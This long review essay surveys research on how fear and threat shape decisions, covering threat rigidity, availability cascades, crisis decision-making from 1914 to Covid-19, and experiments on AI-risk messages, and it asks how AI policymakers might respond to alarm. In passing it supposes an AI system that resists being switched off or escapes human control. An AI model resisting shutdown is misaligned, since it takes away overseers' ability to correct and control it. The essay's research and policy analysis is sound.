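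In *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information*, Gadarian and Albertson made some participants anxious about immigration, then let them browse a website designed to look like an online news source. The site carried threatening and non-threatening stories about immigration, along with stories on other topics. The anxious participants favoured the threatening stories in what they read, remembered and agreed with.

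Both sides accept that anxious people look for more information, but they disagree about whether those people end up better informed. Reading about threats isn't necessarily a mistake, since an inspector who smells gas should look for a leak rather than reassurance. A legislator who has never considered how an AI system might escape human control may need to read threatening material first. The immigration experiment also didn't measure whether anxious people reached less accurate conclusions. It is more worrying that anxious people agreed more with threatening stories, because this suggests that they examined those stories less critically.

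Anxiety also seems to improve learning only modestly on average. In *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?*, Valentino, Hutchings and colleagues (2008) suspected that anxiety plays a special part in getting people to seek information and learn. Research on emotion and political learning as a whole has found only small positive links, for anger and enthusiasm as well as anxiety.

In *Anxious Politics*, Albertson and Gadarian extend the work to public health, terrorism and climate change. In the closing chapter, *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, they report that anxious people place more trust in political figures, but only in those who seem useful for dealing with the threat. Anxious people also become more willing to support policies that promise protection. Which of these policies they support depends on their party loyalties and on how the parties fight over the issue.

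The people who seem best able to handle the dangers of AI often work for the companies that build it, so an anxious legislator might trust the firms she is supposed to regulate. Which policies seem protective also depends on how the risk is framed. If AI development is framed as a race, going faster can look like the safe choice.

### Stress and ordinary worry

Psychologists studying acute stress induce a much stronger state than the mild anxiety in these experiments. They typically have volunteers give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in icy water, which raises heart rate and stress hormones, and then test the volunteers' decisions within the hour.

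Stress seems to increase risk-taking slightly, the opposite of fear's effect. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Starcke and Brand found that stressed people took more risks and pursued rewards more than others did (d = 0.17). The effect was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy, and close to zero in other tasks. Most experiments on stress and risk are small, however, and researchers have not settled whether stress makes people prefer smaller, earlier rewards to larger, later ones.

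Other evidence suggests that stress may even improve decisions. Shields et al. (2016) acknowledged research in which stress made people act more from habit and take more risks, but they used a broader test of decision-making. It measures, among other things, whether people answer consistently when a question is reworded and whether they know the limits of their knowledge. Participants who had just been through a stressful task in front of judges did better than those who had not. This is one experiment, but it gives reason to doubt that pressure always makes people decide badly.

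A senator who reads a warning about AI three weeks before a vote is not under acute stress. Her heart may briefly beat faster, but by the time she votes she will have slept, talked to her staff and probably heard from industry lobbyists. The stress experiments are more relevant to an official who must decide within an hour whether to shut down a dangerous AI system. Even then, an official who had rehearsed the decision would differ from a volunteer facing an unfamiliar laboratory task.

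The research on mild fear and anxiety is a better guide to the senator's situation. Worry could influence which briefings she asks for, whom she trusts and how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. The worry may also wear off. Experimenters usually measure its effects within minutes, so they rarely learn whether those effects last three weeks. Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts that an emotion will keep affecting judgement until the problem that caused it is resolved. For AI risk that could take years, but the prediction needs testing over weeks of normal work.

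### From private worry to public demand

In *Availability Cascades*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) tried to explain how private worries can grow into a public demand for action. They began with the psychological finding that people judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. In an availability cascade, talk about a danger makes it easier to call to mind and so more believable, which leads to more talk.

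Kuran and Sunstein described two forces that keep a cascade going. Many people know little about a danger, so they take other people's alarm as evidence that it is real. Others doubt it but keep quiet to avoid seeming foolish or heartless. Activists and politicians who understand this can start a cascade by publicising a striking case. Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around an old chemical dump, where local fears grew into a national campaign against toxic waste.

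People can reach a shared mistake even if each of them reasons sensibly. Suppose that members of a legislature speak in turn about whether a danger is real. Before the debate, the two possibilities seem equally likely, and each member's private judgement has a two in three chance of being right. If the first two members are alarmed, the third should join them even if she privately thinks the danger is imaginary, because two opinions outweigh one. The fourth is in the same position, since the third would have sounded alarmed whatever she privately thought. Fifty members may therefore agree on the basis of two opinions. If the danger is imaginary, the chance that the first two members are both wrongly alarmed is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

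Kuran and Sunstein wrote mainly about cases where they thought the public had overreacted. Such cases can show how a cascade works, but not how often cascades lead to bad policy. A cascade is also hard to recognise while it is happening, because a sudden rush of concern about AI might mean that people are copying one another or that each of them has seen the same good evidence. Asking members for their written views before a debate would help tell the two apart.

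The same process can spread complacency. If the danger in the example is real, there is also a one-in-nine chance that the first two speakers are both wrongly reassured and everyone else follows them. Members who are privately worried may then keep quiet for fear of seeming like cranks, which resembles the timidity MIRI complained about in Washington.

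## Research on how organisations behave under threat

Colleagues, superiors and rules can dampen or amplify the fear that legislators and engineers feel. Management researchers have studied how organisations respond to danger, mostly in companies that were losing money or customers. Their best-known theory, threat rigidity, predicts that organisations under threat take in less information, centralise control and fall back on familiar responses.

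### The threat-rigidity argument

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the theory in 1981. By a threat they meant, as Amabile and Conti (1999) explain in *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity*, an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* summarises how they applied the idea at three levels:

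- **Individual.** A person under stress pays attention to fewer things and returns to the response she has learned best.
- **Group.** Members close ranks behind their leader, press one another to agree and ignore unusual solutions.
- **Organisation.** Senior managers take more decisions themselves, use fewer sources of information and rely on what the organisation already knows how to do.

The theory predicts that group members will close ranks only when the threat comes from outside and they think they can beat it. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, it predicts that they will quarrel, question their leader and loosen control. A regulator might therefore become more united after a foreign cyberattack but more divided after a scandal of its own making.

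Staw and colleagues based the theory entirely on earlier research. Their evidence on individuals came largely from stress experiments of the 1940s and 1950s, and their evidence on groups from research on cohesion and conformity. For organisations, they used studies of crises and cutbacks. The earlier researchers had meant somewhat different things by threat and control, and Staw and colleagues admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. The claim that a ministry behaves like a stressed individual is only a plausible hypothesis.

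They also did not think rigidity was always harmful. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that the term acquired its negative meaning later. A food regulator that has handled many salmonella outbreaks should probably follow its usual procedure for the next one, because rethinking it would waste time. Rigidity is dangerous when the situation has changed so much that old lessons no longer apply. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, similarly concludes that learned responses can work but often fail against a large, unforeseen and new threat.

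AI could present both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Fraudsters who use AI to write convincing emails are still committing fraud, which existing agencies know how to investigate. Those agencies have no comparable experience of an AI system that resists being switched off.

### Why losses might make organisations bolder

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts almost the opposite of rigidity. It holds that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. Suppose a manager must choose between a certain loss of $3 million and an 80% chance of losing $4 million. The gamble has a larger average loss, $3.2 million, but the theory predicts that most people will take it for the chance of losing nothing. This implies that a company in trouble will be more willing than usual to take risks.

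The behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963, also predicts change after bad results. Managers compare results with a target, such as last year's profit, and look for new solutions when results fall short. *Strengthening or Restricting?*, a study of companies during the Covid-19 pandemic, notes that the theory predicts this "as long as the stress is not too extreme".

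Researchers have tried to reconcile these predictions. Shimizu suggested in 2007 that small losses lead organisations to search for solutions and take risks, while large losses make them rigid. Among American public companies, worse performance made managers more likely to sell off a business, but the effect levelled off as performance fell further, as he had predicted. De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, objects that Staw and colleagues meant their theory to cover any situation that feels threatening, including a small loss.

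De Schryver prefers a model by March and Zur Shapira in which a manager's response depends on what she compares her results with. If profits are just below target, she takes risks to reach it. If that fails and profits fall towards bankruptcy, she focuses on survival instead and stops taking risks. Managers with different targets can also disagree about whether the same profits are a problem, and may then put off the decision.

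In *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues distinguish between losing resources, such as money, and losing control over events. They argue that managers who fear losing resources will try unconventional responses, while those who fear losing control will do what respected organisations normally do. Their examples include a university that adopted new budgeting practices when it might lose funding, and activist organisations that adopted conventional structures to keep control.

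In earlier studies, managers' perceptions of the two kinds of threat correlated at only 0.50 to 0.56, so managers often notice one without the other. When managers can't tell which kind they face, George and colleagues expect them to combine practical changes with separate symbolic ones. Their paper is theoretical, and its examples illustrate the argument but don't test it.

### What tests of the theory have found

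More than four decades of research have produced little direct support for threat rigidity. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the literature and found that researchers had strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments and had done little to develop it. They asked for clearer accounts of which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions, and for better methods of tracing it across levels and over time. Without these, it is hard to say whether a warning of catastrophe in ten years would affect a ministry the way falling sales affect a company.

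Threat rigidity is hard to test partly because researchers can see what an organisation does more easily than how it decided. De Schryver complains that most tests measure only risk-taking. A company might reject a risky project because frightened managers ignored new information, or because they studied the information carefully and found the project was bad. Only the first is threat rigidity, but both would look the same in the company's accounts.

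In *Managerial autism*, a study of five fast-growing young Australian firms, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues suggested that rigid management could help cause a crisis as well as result from one. So a researcher who finds rigid firms in trouble can't assume that the trouble made them rigid.

*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, by Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, provides somewhat better evidence. It separates the kinds of threat that matter in prospect theory from those that matter in threat-rigidity theory. Threats affected organisations' actions as the earlier literature predicted, but opportunities did not. This suggests that the two theories may describe different situations and could both be partly right.

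Experiments can settle the direction of cause and effect, but they came late to this field. Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, gave 150 American adults six business scenarios, each in a different industry. In three, a change in the law, demand or competition threatened the company, and in the other three it offered an opportunity. Participants chose to innovate in 65% of the threats and 72% of the opportunities. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 150 people, but first asked them how much they would regret a failed innovation. The gap widened, to 58% of threats and 77% of opportunities, perhaps because the question made participants think about regret.

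Zürn and colleagues suggest that threats make innovation look less risky compared with doing nothing, so people who seek risk when facing a loss may choose to do nothing. That would reconcile their results with prospect theory. But participants still considered innovation the more uncertain option in 66% of the threats, so this can explain only some of the reluctance to innovate. Regret explained very little of it.

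Even under threat, most choices were to innovate. The scenarios had no neutral version, so the appeal of the opportunities may explain some of the gap. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices alone, with no boss who could take over the decision and no colleagues to silence. The experiments therefore tested only one part of the theory, that threat makes individuals cautious about change.

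*Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, a doctoral thesis by Laycock (2025), reports results that he calls "contrary to the notion of threat rigidity". He built a virtual world in which the threat was part of the decision task, not a distraction from it. People under threat improved more slowly and ended with lower scores, but they were less likely to stick to one choice and more responsive to short-term rewards. In a second task, people under threat also adjusted more to feedback.

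If Laycock's results carry over to politics, a frightened legislature might rewrite its AI bill after every alarming news story rather than cling to old rules. Either would be a poor way to decide. However, his participants were individuals too, and organisations change course more slowly because of their procedures and budgets.

### Newspapers facing the internet

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of eight newspaper organisations is the most useful case for thinking about AI policy, because he separated how much an organisation spends on a problem from how the organisation works. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* explains his term "resource rigidity" as a failure to change what an organisation invests in, and "routine rigidity" as a failure to change the processes that use the investment.

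Gilbert found that when managers saw digital publishing as a threat, their organisations spent more on it but held more tightly to existing ways of working. In Gilbert's terms, resource rigidity fell and routine rigidity rose. A newspaper might, for example, hire a large web team and then have it reproduce the printed paper on a screen.

Each theory can explain part of this. Prospect theory predicts that managers who fear a loss will risk money to avoid it, and threat-rigidity theory predicts that they will handle the new project in the way they know best. Someone who looked only at budgets would have concluded that alarm had worked.

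Gilbert (2006), in *Change in the presence of residual fit*, followed a single newspaper organisation over time and argued that companies typically do not respond to the opportunities in a major change until they see them as a threat. He also found that one company could hold both views, opportunity and threat, at once. The usual explanation is that a separate unit can treat the new technology as an opportunity and experiment with it, while worried executives at the parent company keep funding it.

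According to Nieman Reports, Gilbert's work drew on wider research with Clay Christensen, known for his writing on disruptive innovation. Over two and a half years, they conducted a field study of 18 newspaper companies, a statistical study of the 100 largest metropolitan papers in the United States and 71 interviews. Although this is a lot of material about one industry, comparing eight organisations cannot rule out that other differences between them explain the results. Managers who have just approved a large budget may also exaggerate the danger to justify it.

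König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, looked for the same pattern in book retailing and telecommunications. They found too many anomalies to explain companies' behaviour on a single scale from threat to opportunity, so they separated whether managers expected a loss or a gain from how much control they felt they had. The main results compare as follows:

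| Question | Gilbert | König and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does a threat release money? | Yes | Only when managers feel a moderate degree of control |
| Can an opportunity release money? | No | Yes, if managers think it important and feel strongly in control |
| Does a threat harden routines? | Yes | It can, when managers feel they have little control |
| Does a separate unit help? | Yes | Yes, by giving its staff a sense of gain and control |

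The entry *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* in FORRT's catalogue of replications records the result as "mixed". The finding that a threat can lead to more spending without better practice still holds, but Gilbert's claim that only a threat releases money does not. König and colleagues' results on control resemble those of health experiments in which frightening messages worked better when people believed in the remedy. Managers who feel helpless may neither spend money nor change how they work.

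### AI ministries, regulators and laboratories

Two recent studies connect threat rigidity with AI, but both are about employees. *How Ambivalence Toward Digital–AI Transformation Affects Taking-Charge Behavior* reports that mixed feelings about digital and AI change make workers less likely to take the initiative. *Navigating the Digital Storm*, a meta-analysis of job insecurity caused by technology, uses the theory to argue that insecure workers put in less effort and fall back on habit. A regulator who hears that AI could kill everyone has a different worry, and her own job is probably safe. Applying the theory to AI ministries, regulators and laboratories is therefore an inference.

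If the theory does apply, an alarmed agency would fall back on the kind of regulation it already knows. A medicines agency might propose testing and licensing each AI model like a drug, and a privacy regulator might ask for more paperwork about personal data. Senior officials would take over decisions that specialists used to make, consult fewer outsiders and share less information.

Each of these responses could also be sensible. Testing a product before its release is an old idea that may suit AI well. Officials may need to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw until someone has fixed it. Centralising a decision can speed it up, and Kelman and colleagues' interviews suggest that government sometimes needs this. A familiar rule is a sign of rigidity only if officials adopted it without asking whether it fits.

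Researchers could look for rigidity by comparing an agency's records before and after a major warning. They could count the outside experts consulted and the options considered, and note who made the final decision. Comparing the agency with a similar one that had not received the warning would help separate the warning's effects from those of a new minister or a smaller budget. Even then, a drop in the number of experts consulted would be hard to interpret if the agency had already heard from the best ones.

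Gilbert's distinction suggests checking practice separately from spending, because the size of a budget can show how worried officials are, but the benefit depends on what they buy. A government might triple its AI safety budget and spend it all on reports that no official has to act on. An AI company might hire more safety researchers but give them no power to delay a product. In the earlier worked example, doubling the symbolic measure's budget would not make it more useful if it still removed the same share of the risk.

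The type of alarm may matter too. A race framing presents a rival as an outside threat that people may hope to beat, so Staw and colleagues' theory predicts that groups will unite and ignore dissent. An extinction warning may instead direct attention to a laboratory's own work. If staff think their product is the danger, or expect efforts to control it to fail, the theory predicts more dissent and weaker leadership. Dissent might improve a safety decision by bringing out objections, or it might stop the laboratory from agreeing on any precaution.

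George and colleagues' theory suggests that officials may also respond differently to a fear of losing control than to a fear of losing resources. Warnings that humans may lose control of AI could make officials feel that they have little control themselves, and they might respond by copying another government's law. Warnings about losing markets to China are partly about losing resources, so they might encourage a riskier response, such as dropping safety rules to help domestic companies catch up. But the same warning can raise both fears, and König and colleagues found that a moderate sense of control matters, so the response is harder to predict from the wording alone.

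Officials also fear public blame, whether or not they worry about extinction. In studies that included military personnel and civilians, Laycock found that people who worried about being judged badly were less motivated to engage with complexity. A minister who expects newspapers to attack any mistake might therefore prefer a ban or a refusal to regulate over a more complicated measure that fits the evidence better. Laycock suggests that training designed to help people improve, rather than grade them, may reduce this problem.

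*Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends that organisations prepare by borrowing from high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few accidents, and from crew resource management, which trains aircrew to share information and challenge a captain's mistakes. An AI regulator could rehearse an emergency in which a junior analyst has evidence that contradicts the director. It could also give unfamiliar work to a separate unit, as Gilbert's newspapers did. The unit would be freer to experiment, but it would need enough authority to make ministries and companies act on what it learned.

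## Historical evidence on government decisions in crises

Governments have sometimes had only days to decide whether to risk a war or shut down a country, and the people deciding were often frightened. Political scientists usually define a crisis by its high stakes, short time and surprise. Hermann (1969), who worked on that definition, complained that researchers built their case studies so differently that it was hard to generalize from them. Alexander George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, added exhaustion as a source of strain, because a long confrontation gives officials little chance to rest. Leaders also worry about their own reputations and their party's prospects, so not all of their fear is about the danger itself.

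Researchers study government decisions in crises by counting features of speeches and diplomatic messages, comparing crises that ended differently, or reconstructing deliberations from minutes, recordings and memoirs. Herek, Janis and Huth used the last two methods in their study of 19 presidential crises.

Laboratory research led George to expect that moderate stress improves performance and extreme stress harms it. But he warned that the turning point differs between people, tasks and groups, which makes the idea hard to use and almost impossible to refute. Detailed studies of past crises found that the quality of decisions often improved or stayed acceptable. However, the researchers had no direct measure of stress, so they could not easily tell moderate stress from extreme stress.

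Some leaders did break down. Stalin apparently became depressed for a time after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and the British prime minister Anthony Eden nearly collapsed physically and emotionally after the failed invasion of Suez in 1956. An official from the Kennedy administration told George that two of the president's advisers became passive during the Cuban missile crisis and could not do their jobs. Colleagues took over their duties, and the group is generally thought to have performed well.

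George also reported that stress can loosen bureaucratic habits. Officials often search more widely for information in an emergency than in normal times, which is nearly the opposite of threat rigidity. But if crises come often or leave very little time, agencies tend to apply their existing plans without adapting them.

### What leaders wrote before wars

In 1965 Holsti studied the messages European leaders exchanged before the First World War to see whether growing stress changed how they saw time and their alternatives. He used content analysis, in which researchers code and count features of texts. In a later summary, which George quotes, he reported that leaders often ignored information that did not fit their expectations and concentrated on immediate consequences. They thought they and their allies had few options left, but their enemies were still fairly free to choose. Each government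 could therefore believe that only the other side was able to prevent the war.

Fear also grew because of how each side reported the other's words. In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, Winter (2003) studied British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914. Each side's reports exaggerated the desire for power in the other side's statements and toned it down in its own. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 did not follow this pattern.

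Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, measured integrative complexity, a score for how far a text recognises and connects different viewpoints. On the usual scale from 1 to 7, "The rebels understand only force" would score 1. A text that recognises more than one view scores about 3, and higher if it also connects them, for example by saying that force might deter the rebels but drive moderates to join the rebellion.

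Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) compared government leaders' messages from two crises that ended in war, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950, with messages from three that ended peacefully: Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962. They scored each message for integrative complexity, which is the degree to which it recognizes different perspectives and connects them. Complexity was significantly lower in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, it fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

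Other comparisons have found similar results. *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) scored the complexity of UN speeches about the Middle East from 20 of the years between 1947 and 1976. Complexity was generally lower in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. *War Motives*, which compared nine pairs of crises, also found higher complexity in the crises that stayed peaceful.

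*War Motives* also scored how much governments wrote about power compared with friendly relations. A higher number means more emphasis on power:

| Messages between governments | Early in the crisis | Late in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, July 1914 | −8.33 | 3.33 |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1962 | 10.67 | −10.50 |

Early messages in the 1962 crisis contained far more talk of power than those in the 1914 crisis, so anyone judging by them would have expected war in 1962 rather than 1914.

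This evidence doesn't prove that simple thinking causes wars. A leader who has already decided to fight may simplify his messages to rally support, in which case the decision lowers the complexity score. Staff also draft many of the texts, so the scores may not reflect the leader's own thinking. And a complex view can be wrong. For example, Churchill's opinion of Hitler in the 1930s was less balanced than Chamberlain's, but more accurate.

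*The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023) examined violence and the gravity of the threat separately in crises faced by leaders of three great powers. The leaders' integrative complexity was lower in crises that began with violence but higher in those that threatened a country's existence or could gravely damage it. Lower complexity was also associated with more extreme responses, but this link was no longer significant after controlling for violence and the gravity of the threat. If the pattern is general, a warning of extinction might lead to more careful thought than an actual attack does. But these results are correlations, and leaders facing a grave threat may have had more time or better advice.

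### Hope, time and groupthink

Irving Janis and Leon Mann tried to explain why fear leads to careful thought in some cases and not in others. Their conflict theory, published in 1977, concerns people who see serious risks both in carrying on as before and in the most obvious alternative. It predicts that their response depends on two beliefs:

| Do they hope to find a better option? | Do they think there is time to look for it? | Predicted response |
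|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Defensive avoidance |
| Yes | No | Hasty search ("hypervigilance") |
| Yes | Yes | Careful search ("vigilance") |

Defensive avoidance can take several forms in government. George describes officials who procrastinate by telling themselves that a decision isn't urgent. Others make a hard choice feel easy by exaggerating the merits of one option and the faults of the rest. They may look decisive even though they have stopped weighing the evidence. In a hasty search, people switch frantically between options and then choose one that promises immediate relief.

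Janis thought hope was especially important when the danger was enormous. In *Problems of International Crisis Management in the Nuclear Age*, he argued that people who feel hopeless about nuclear war will not want to think about it or listen to others discuss it. Witte's model makes a similar prediction about people who doubt the remedy, but Janis and Mann also consider time pressure. On their theory, a campaigner who tells legislators that they have a week to act on AI encourages them to pass the first bill available, so a warning should also explain how long legislators have to compare the options. But if they really have only a week, telling them they have longer wastes that time.

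Frightened officials can also reassure one another too much. Janis used the word "groupthink" for when members of a close group agree in order to feel secure and stop testing their plan against the facts. *Anxiety and defective decision making* restates the theory that anxiety leads to premature agreement unless something else in the group prevents it. The paper is conceptual and adds no new test. George mentions that aides to President Johnson noticed his Vietnam War advisers had begun to act like an embattled group protecting itself from criticism.

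### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. They kept the discovery secret for six days while they discussed diplomacy, a naval blockade, air strikes of different sizes, an invasion and doing nothing. Kennedy chose the blockade, which left him free to negotiate or escalate later. He then helped end the crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

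In 1914, by contrast, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum, and Germany's war plan depended on attacking before Russia was ready. Some of the difference between the two crises therefore came from deadlines and military plans rather than from how well the leaders coped with fear.

The Americans were under strain, but *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* found that their thinking remained moderately complex even in the most dangerous moments. Changes in their complexity scores were consistent with the ideas that people think harder about important problems and that severe stress can eventually disrupt their thinking.

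Fear may have made American and Soviet leaders more careful. George thought a shared fear of nuclear war was probably the main reason no confrontation between the two countries had led to fighting between their forces. This is the best historical support for wanting policymakers to be afraid of a catastrophe. But Kennedy and Khrushchev knew which actions might start a nuclear war, so fear gave them a reason to avoid those actions. AI researchers disagree about which systems or decisions would be disastrous, and officials cannot work out what to avoid just by being afraid.

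The way Kennedy ran his meetings probably mattered too. Eighteen months before the missile crisis, he and several of the same advisers had approved the Bay of Pigs landing, a failed invasion of Cuba by exiles. Janis regarded that decision as groupthink and the missile crisis as a case of better procedure. The discussion was better in 1962, although the danger was far greater. Kennedy encouraged his advisers to challenge one another and stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak freely.

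Kennedy was also lucky. American leaders did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. If the same careful discussion had led Kennedy to invade, the crisis might now be a standard example of bad judgement. The 1914 and 1962 crises are not independent cases either, because Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began and wanted to avoid repeating it.

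### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The law gave the government wider powers to intercept communications and obtain business records, and made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1 and the House of Representatives by 357 to 66.

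Congress considered alternatives to the Patriot Act, but most were versions of the same package. The Bush administration sent a draft soon after the September 11 attacks and pressed for quick approval. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a version with tighter limits on surveillance. House leaders then replaced it with a text close to the Senate's, and many members had little time to read the replacement. While Congress was still settling the final text, an anthrax letter reached the Senate majority leader's office.

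Later reviews of the Patriot Act were mixed. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission judged the law's information-sharing provisions beneficial on balance but called for a full and informed debate about the law. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had seriously misused national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, but did not find that the misuse amounted to criminal misconduct.

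The government also used the Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

Congress had set several of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, which left some room to correct mistakes, but it later made most of them permanent. Alarm probably helped remove real obstacles to sharing intelligence, but the rush also let through powers that needed more scrutiny. Officials had wanted some of those powers for years, which suggests that fear may favour whatever proposals are already available, whether or not they suit the danger.

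### Britain's response to Covid-19

In early 2020 the British government was arguably not frightened enough of Covid-19. In *Module 2 Report*, a statement on the findings of the public inquiry she chairs, Heather Hallett described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". The governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, but they relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was prepared.

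The government announced restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett accepted that ministers had no choice by then, but blamed this on their earlier failures. She said the evidence suggested that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. If ministers had introduced the 16 March restrictions sooner, they might have needed a shorter lockdown, or none. These estimates describe events that didn't happen, so nobody can test them directly.

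Before the first Covid-19 lockdown, ministers in the UK's four governments had examined few options properly. None of the governments had planned for a lockdown or looked closely enough at what it would do to children, vulnerable people or the economy. The full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), describes early decisions as skewed by a dashboard of easily measured data, which left out harms such as missed schooling. One witness said that balancing health against the economy had become a "tug-of-war" instead of a search for the best outcome. From May 2020 a new taskforce brought the evidence together, but the governments repeated many of their mistakes that autumn.

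Worries about the public's reaction may have added to the delay in the UK's Covid-19 lockdown. *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'* (Wood, 2020) reported that officials expected people to tire of restrictions, although Robert West, one of the government's behavioural advisers, said that behavioural science recognised no such effect. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) traced the mistake to an assumption that the public reasons badly, especially in a crisis. Officials who play down a danger to avoid panic may be making the same assumption.

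On 22 March 2020, the day before ministers announced the UK lockdown, behavioural advisers recommended making some people more afraid. Their paper, the UK government's *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020), set out ten ways to get the public to keep their distance. One was to use "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to increase complacent people's sense of personal threat. The advisers said the messages must also explain how people could reduce the threat, and cited the meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok.

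They rated this option highly for effectiveness, but only in combination with others. They warned that its side effects could be negative, as they did for only two other options, compulsion and social disapproval. They wrote the paper quickly, with limited review. The paper was about how to get people to follow restrictions, and does not show that fear drove the decision to lock down.

It also does not show that the advisers ran a campaign of fear. The chair of their group, SPI-B, told the inquiry he did not think the group had any particular involvement with specific campaigns. By 1 April, the group's paper *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020) was reporting high adherence. This is weak evidence about the effect of frightening messages, because the lockdown was compulsory and people could see that the virus was killing thousands.

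The government's main message, "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives", came from political communications staff and an outside agency. According to Hallett, 94% of the public saw and clearly understood it. But a later report from the inquiry found that the message had discouraged people from seeking treatment even for heart attacks (The Independent, *Government's 'stay at home' messaging may have cost thousands of lives*, 2026). Some were afraid of catching the virus in hospital, and others did not want to burden the health service.

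In May the government switched to "Stay Alert". David Halpern, who ran a team of behavioural specialists, told the inquiry that the new message caused anxiety "but with no clear call to action". Hallett recommended that governments explain the risk, their strategy for dealing with it and what people need to do.

### From past crises to AI

Researchers tend to choose crises that are famous for their outcomes, such as the outbreak of the First World War and the Cuban missile crisis. Historians naturally look for errors in the first and good judgement in the second. They have less reason to study a frightened government that quietly prevented a disaster, or a calm one that took a foolish risk and suffered no harm. A fairer test would compare governments that faced similar dangers and had similar evidence but differed in how afraid they were, though such cases would be hard to find.

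The effects of alarming language are also hard to separate from those of real danger. Members of Congress in 2001 were responding to nearly 3,000 deaths, not just to speeches about terrorism. British ministers in March 2020 had forecasts of mass death and could see hospitals filling in Italy. Those events frightened them but were also evidence of the risk. Even if fear changed their decisions, the same events might have justified the change.

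Most of these crises also began with a sudden event, whereas warnings about AI mostly concern a catastrophe that has not happened and may never happen. Legislators who hear such warnings usually have time to hold hearings and compare bills, and to consult people who disagree, as Kennedy's advisers did in six days. But without an attack or a rising death toll to force a decision, they can also keep telling themselves that the problem isn't urgent.

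## Experiments on AI risk messages and public opinion

Public pressure can force legislators to make a decision even without a disaster. That pressure depends on salience, meaning how important an issue seems to people compared with other issues. If a voter tells a pollster that she wants strict AI laws but chooses a candidate for his views on rent, her representative can ignore her views on AI without losing her vote.

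*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) cites evidence that elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome when an issue has low salience. It also reports a five-country survey in which people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) argues that as AI moves from specialist debate into mass politics, public opinion has more influence on which AI rules politicians can credibly pursue.

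Experiments on the public give only indirect evidence about the quality of policy decisions, but they can show whether an alarming message changes what people believe, which policies they support and what they are willing to do. A message that does well on one of these measures often does badly on another.

### Effects on concern

Reading a few headlines can make people think an AI catastrophe is more plausible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing similar across groups, the researchers had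 ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points but no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests.

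Longer texts affect some beliefs more clearly than others. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. After reading it, people viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about whether humans might lose control of AI gave no clear evidence of a change either way.

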